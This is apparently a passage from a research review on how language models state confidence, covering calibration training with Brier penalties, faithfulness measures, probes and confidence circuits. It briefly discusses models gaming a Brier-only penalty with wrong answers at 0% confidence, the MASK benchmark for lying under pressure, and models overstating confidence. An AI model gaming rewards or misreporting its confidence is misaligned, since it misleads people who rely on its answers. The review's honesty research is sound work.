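Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its confidence was unrelated to whether a particular answer was right, much as if it had written "64%" every time. Leading models therefore no longer all report confidence between 80% and 100%. The correlations between confidence and correctness are weaker evidence, because Lee chose texts that contradict a stereotype, and thousands of responses about the same three texts mostly repeat a few judgments. These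 correlations can't show how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on ordinary questions, and Meyer and colleagues' trivia results suggest that it can do so well.

### Training with a Brier penalty

Prompting changes the request and leaves the model as it was. Several later papers instead train the model, using the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average penalty is:

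p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain difference between confidence and outcome, it would average 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, and training would encourage overconfidence.

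A model trained only with a Brier penalty can avoid the penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by adding a reward of 1 for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty also favors accurate confidence, but it would not work here, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

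They used this reward in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

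| Training | HotpotQA | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model to rate answers | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and Brier penalty | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

Rewarding only right answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks. Adding the Brier penalty more than halved the calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy, though an ECE of 0.21 is still large. The gain came mainly from training. When Damani and colleagues merely prompted the model rewarded only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also found that weighting each sampled answer by its trained confidence, a method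 similar to Avg-Conf, picked the right answer more often than a plain majority vote.

*ConfTuner* applies the Brier penalty without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. Xiong and co-authors calculate the penalty for each number and take the average, weighted by those probabilities. The average is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right. The method needs only one answer per question and a record of whether it was right, and 2,000 HotpotQA questions were enough.

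Across five datasets, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. For Qwen it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, and on HotpotQA itself Qwen's ECE was still 0.421. Average AUROC rose to between 0.67 and 0.69 for all three models. The proof identifies the best possible result but does not guarantee that training will reach it. The trained Llama could also rate its confidence in GPT-4o's answers, with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own confidence ratings.

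### The shortage of low confidence

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so another idea is to train a model to state in one reply the confidence that repeated sampling would give. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this in a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. He drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. Despite the title, this target requires an answer key, so it is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) than to sampling consistency.

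The registered plan failed. To avoid teaching the model false answers, it kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were therefore high, and the model learned to write 95% regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then restored the other questions, a change he had not preregistered. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now stated almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%, and its answers at those levels were right 22% and 77% of the time. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original. The result comes from one small model and one training run, so it needs replication.

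Reinforcement learning can run into the same shortage. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%. A model learns only from the values it tries. For each possible value, the strength of the training signal is:

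probability of writing the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, the training signal for that value is at most a thousandth of full strength, even if 30% is exactly right. *ConfTuner* calculates the penalty for every number, but the average it takes follows the same formula, so it has the same problem.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error (ECE) fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its stated confidence among a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

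Their remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, each right response gets 70% and each wrong one 20%, so the average is still 40%. They then select equal numbers of responses for every target value and train the model on the reasoning of right responses only. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

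The limit is not absolute, since Qwen2.5-7B also started with an average confidence of about 93% in Damani and colleagues' experiment, and its AUROC on HotpotQA still rose from 0.54 to 0.69. The missing paragraphs may have helped by signaling which questions the model could not answer.

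## Is a model that states calibrated confidence an honest one?

Xiong and colleagues wanted confidence scores because people need them to make reliable decisions. Other researchers linked confidence to honesty, and they disagree about what honesty requires.

### Definitions of honesty

Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and not deceiving people. Under this definition, calibration is part of honesty, but a calibrated model could still lack the other parts.

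Lin and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an honest model can put into words everything it represents internally and misrepresents none of it. They grant that calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model could imitate a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. But they think such imitation is unlikely in a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions after training.

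In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduce the various definitions of honesty to two requirements. Self-knowledge is recognizing what one does and doesn't know, and self-expression is conveying that knowledge faithfully. They class calibration as self-knowledge, but stated confidence depends on both. A model that writes 95% and is right half the time may either lack usable information about its accuracy or have it and fail to express it, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is the same in both cases.

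Developers have also adopted the idea. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their confidence as part of honesty. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

### Calibration and faithful expression

Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Faithful expression* means that the stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by sampling several answers to the same question. Suppose a model's samples agree 95% of the time on each of many questions, and it states 95% confidence, but most of its answers are wrong. Its stated confidence is faithful but badly calibrated. If its samples split evenly between two answers and it still states 95%,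 its stated confidence is unfaithful, whichever answer is right.

A model can also be calibrated but unfaithful. Suppose its samples agree 95% of the time, but it states 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. The stated number is useful to the reader but does not match the model's internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that calibration can make a model less truthful about itself. Their example is a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it. Calibration might require the model to write that it is really not sure, which would misrepresent its confidence.

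The hedge need not be dishonest, though. A person who feels certain but knows they have often been wrong about a subject can sincerely say "60%". A model that has learned how often it is right on a type of question could do the same, and training with a Brier penalty rewards this. The hedge misrepresents the model only if nothing inside the model corresponds to the lower number.

Yona and colleagues also argue that faithful expression is more practical than calibration, because it requires only information the model already has. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by hedging all of them equally, like the model that writes "70%" beside everything.

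### The gap between samples and stated confidence

Xiong and colleagues found that on arithmetic word problems, agreement among five sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did. The samples therefore contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect.

High stated confidence is not by itself evidence of deception when a model's answers vary between attempts. A model writing one reply has no access to the others it might have written. Once it has written out working that ends in 42, it may put nearly all its probability on 42, even if other attempts would have ended in 35. Its high stated confidence could then reflect its state at that moment, or it could be a habit copied from human text, as Xiong and colleagues suggested. To be deceptive, the model would have to represent a lower confidence than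 the one it states.

Li and colleagues nevertheless list confidently presenting wrong answers among dishonest behaviors. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, separates lying from being wrong. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and as a mistake if it is false but agrees with the belief. The experiments on word problems did not include a similar test for confidence, which would elicit a percentage neutrally and then again under pressure to sound certain.

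A more basic objection is that agreement among samples may not measure belief at all. Agreement depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. Raising the temperature makes samples disagree more, but it would be odd to conclude that the model's belief had changed. Agreement also depends on how the model reaches its answers, since an error in one step can produce different answers even when the method usually works. Sampling shows how stable an answer is, and treating that stability as the model's real confidence is an assumption.

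### Measuring faithful expression

Yona and colleagues introduced a measure of faithful expression based on that assumption. For each claim in a reply, they estimate its *decisiveness*, the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. They then draw 20 more answers and take the share that do not contradict the claim as the model's confidence:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

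If a model gives an answer without hedging, a decisiveness of 1, and half of its sampled answers contradict it, the score is 0.5. Models are compared by averaging their scores so that every level of confidence counts equally.

They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. The hedges were poorly placed, with models often hedging when their samples agreed and answering flatly when they disagreed.

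A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, which Yona and colleagues treat as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes it the same way. But a model that always sounded 50% sure, whatever its confidence, would be off by only 0.25 on average and score about 0.75, higher than any model in the study. A model can therefore score better by hedging more, even if its hedges don't match its confidence any better. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the scores are.

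Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 when models weren't asked to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. They also compared the language model's decisiveness ratings with human ratings of 300 hedged answers. Their rating method correlated with the human ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the original method, so the earlier scores are rough.

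Faithfulness had little to do with whether internal confidence was accurate. Across datasets, its correlation with expected calibration error ranged from −0.31 to 0.58 depending on the model, and for nine of the 16 models it was within 0.25 of zero. Liu and colleagues also report that two methods designed to improve calibration sharply reduced faithfulness. For GPT-4o mini on one set of trivia questions, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other. These figures need caution, because even the worst possible wording scores about 0.2 if every level of confidence counts equally. A score of 0.13 therefore suggests that some levels were missing from the average.

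The paper MetaFaith proposes a method of the same name, a set of prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer. The prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. Part of the rise in the faithfulness score could come from more hedging.

### Evidence from inside models

A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple statistical model trained to predict some property from the activations. Cacioli trained probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B's trivia answers were right. Their AUROC was between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where in the model they read the activations, compared with 0.554 for the original model's stated confidence.

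A model's stated confidence can rank its answers well but still be poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe and a forecasting model's stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe had a lower calibration error (an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093). When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe learns to assign probabilities from answers that researchers have marked right or wrong, so this result does not show that the model had a calibrated probability and withheld it.

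In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and in Qwen2.5-7B the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 is perpendicular). They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence. Pushing activations along a confidence direction moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%. When the researchers used the accuracy signal to decide how far to push, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven.

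The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and signals along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. Miao and Ungar also calculated the directions another way, subtracting the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and doing the same for accuracy. The cosine then reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without answering, and −0.63 when it answered and rated itself in one reply. The relation between the two signals evidently depends on the prompt and on how researchers measure it.

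In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate stated confidence. They took wrong answers that the models had given with high confidence, swapped in the correct answer, and kept the cases where confidence then fell sharply. They compared activations before and after the swap and traced the difference to fewer than 0.6% of the connections between the models' components. Cutting these connections removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

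In a check on one model, replacing its wrong answer with a different wrong one lowered its confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one. Even "board game", given as a man's occupation, lowered confidence in this way. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct, and that this reflects a mismatch with the model's factual uncertainty. But a model that really did favor its wrong answer would also be less confident in a replacement. The result helps explain miscalibration, but it is weaker evidence on whether stated confidence is unfaithful.

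Weakening the circuit reduced Llama's ECE on one trivia set from 0.570 to 0.020. Weakening it slightly less left an ECE of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The final drop in ECE therefore probably made the confidences worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training may avoid this trade-off. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training reduced Llama 3 8B's average overconfidence from 52 percentage points to less than 5, and attributes the change to a sharper mapping from activations to stated confidence rather than a uniform reduction in confidence.

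### Does stated confidence predict what a model does?

If stated confidence reflects something real inside a model, it should help predict the model's behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer, then asked the model in a separate query to rate how likely that answer was to be right on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They later repeated the questions and let the models abstain.

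Stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline in all four models analyzed, even after accounting for answer probabilities and question difficulty. A fifth model was excluded because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Stated confidence was worse than answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Yet activations just before the answer predicted both in Gemma 3 27B.

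A model may have no single internal confidence that its stated confidence could match. The confidence it states and the probabilities it assigns to its answers may each capture part of a richer internal state. If so, a gap between them does not show that the model misreported anything.

The causal evidence from Kumaran and colleagues concerns answer probabilities, while the evidence for stated confidence is correlational. When they changed Gemma's activations along a confidence direction, its abstention rate went from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. But they had derived that direction by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak, so the intervention may have acted partly on the choice to answer or abstain.

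### Humility and introspection

A weather model can issue calibrated forecasts without representing itself, so calibration alone does not establish introspection. Cacioli likewise does not take his trained model's ability to flag its errors as a sign of human-like introspection.

Humility also involves acting on one's limits. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain, it declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that it had originally answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly. The prompt had urged it to be "safe" rather than "sorry", and the result looks more like general caution than a good sense of where it would fail.

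One reply is that honesty about confidence doesn't need human-like introspection. A fuel gauge has no self-awareness, but it reports the fuel level because the fuel moves the needle. Stated confidence could be faithful in the same sense if changes in the model's internal uncertainty changed the number it wrote. Researchers can test that by altering the uncertainty while keeping the question the same. Because a language model, unlike a gauge, might deceive someone, the test would also have to show that the number stays the same when the model has a reason to sound more certain.
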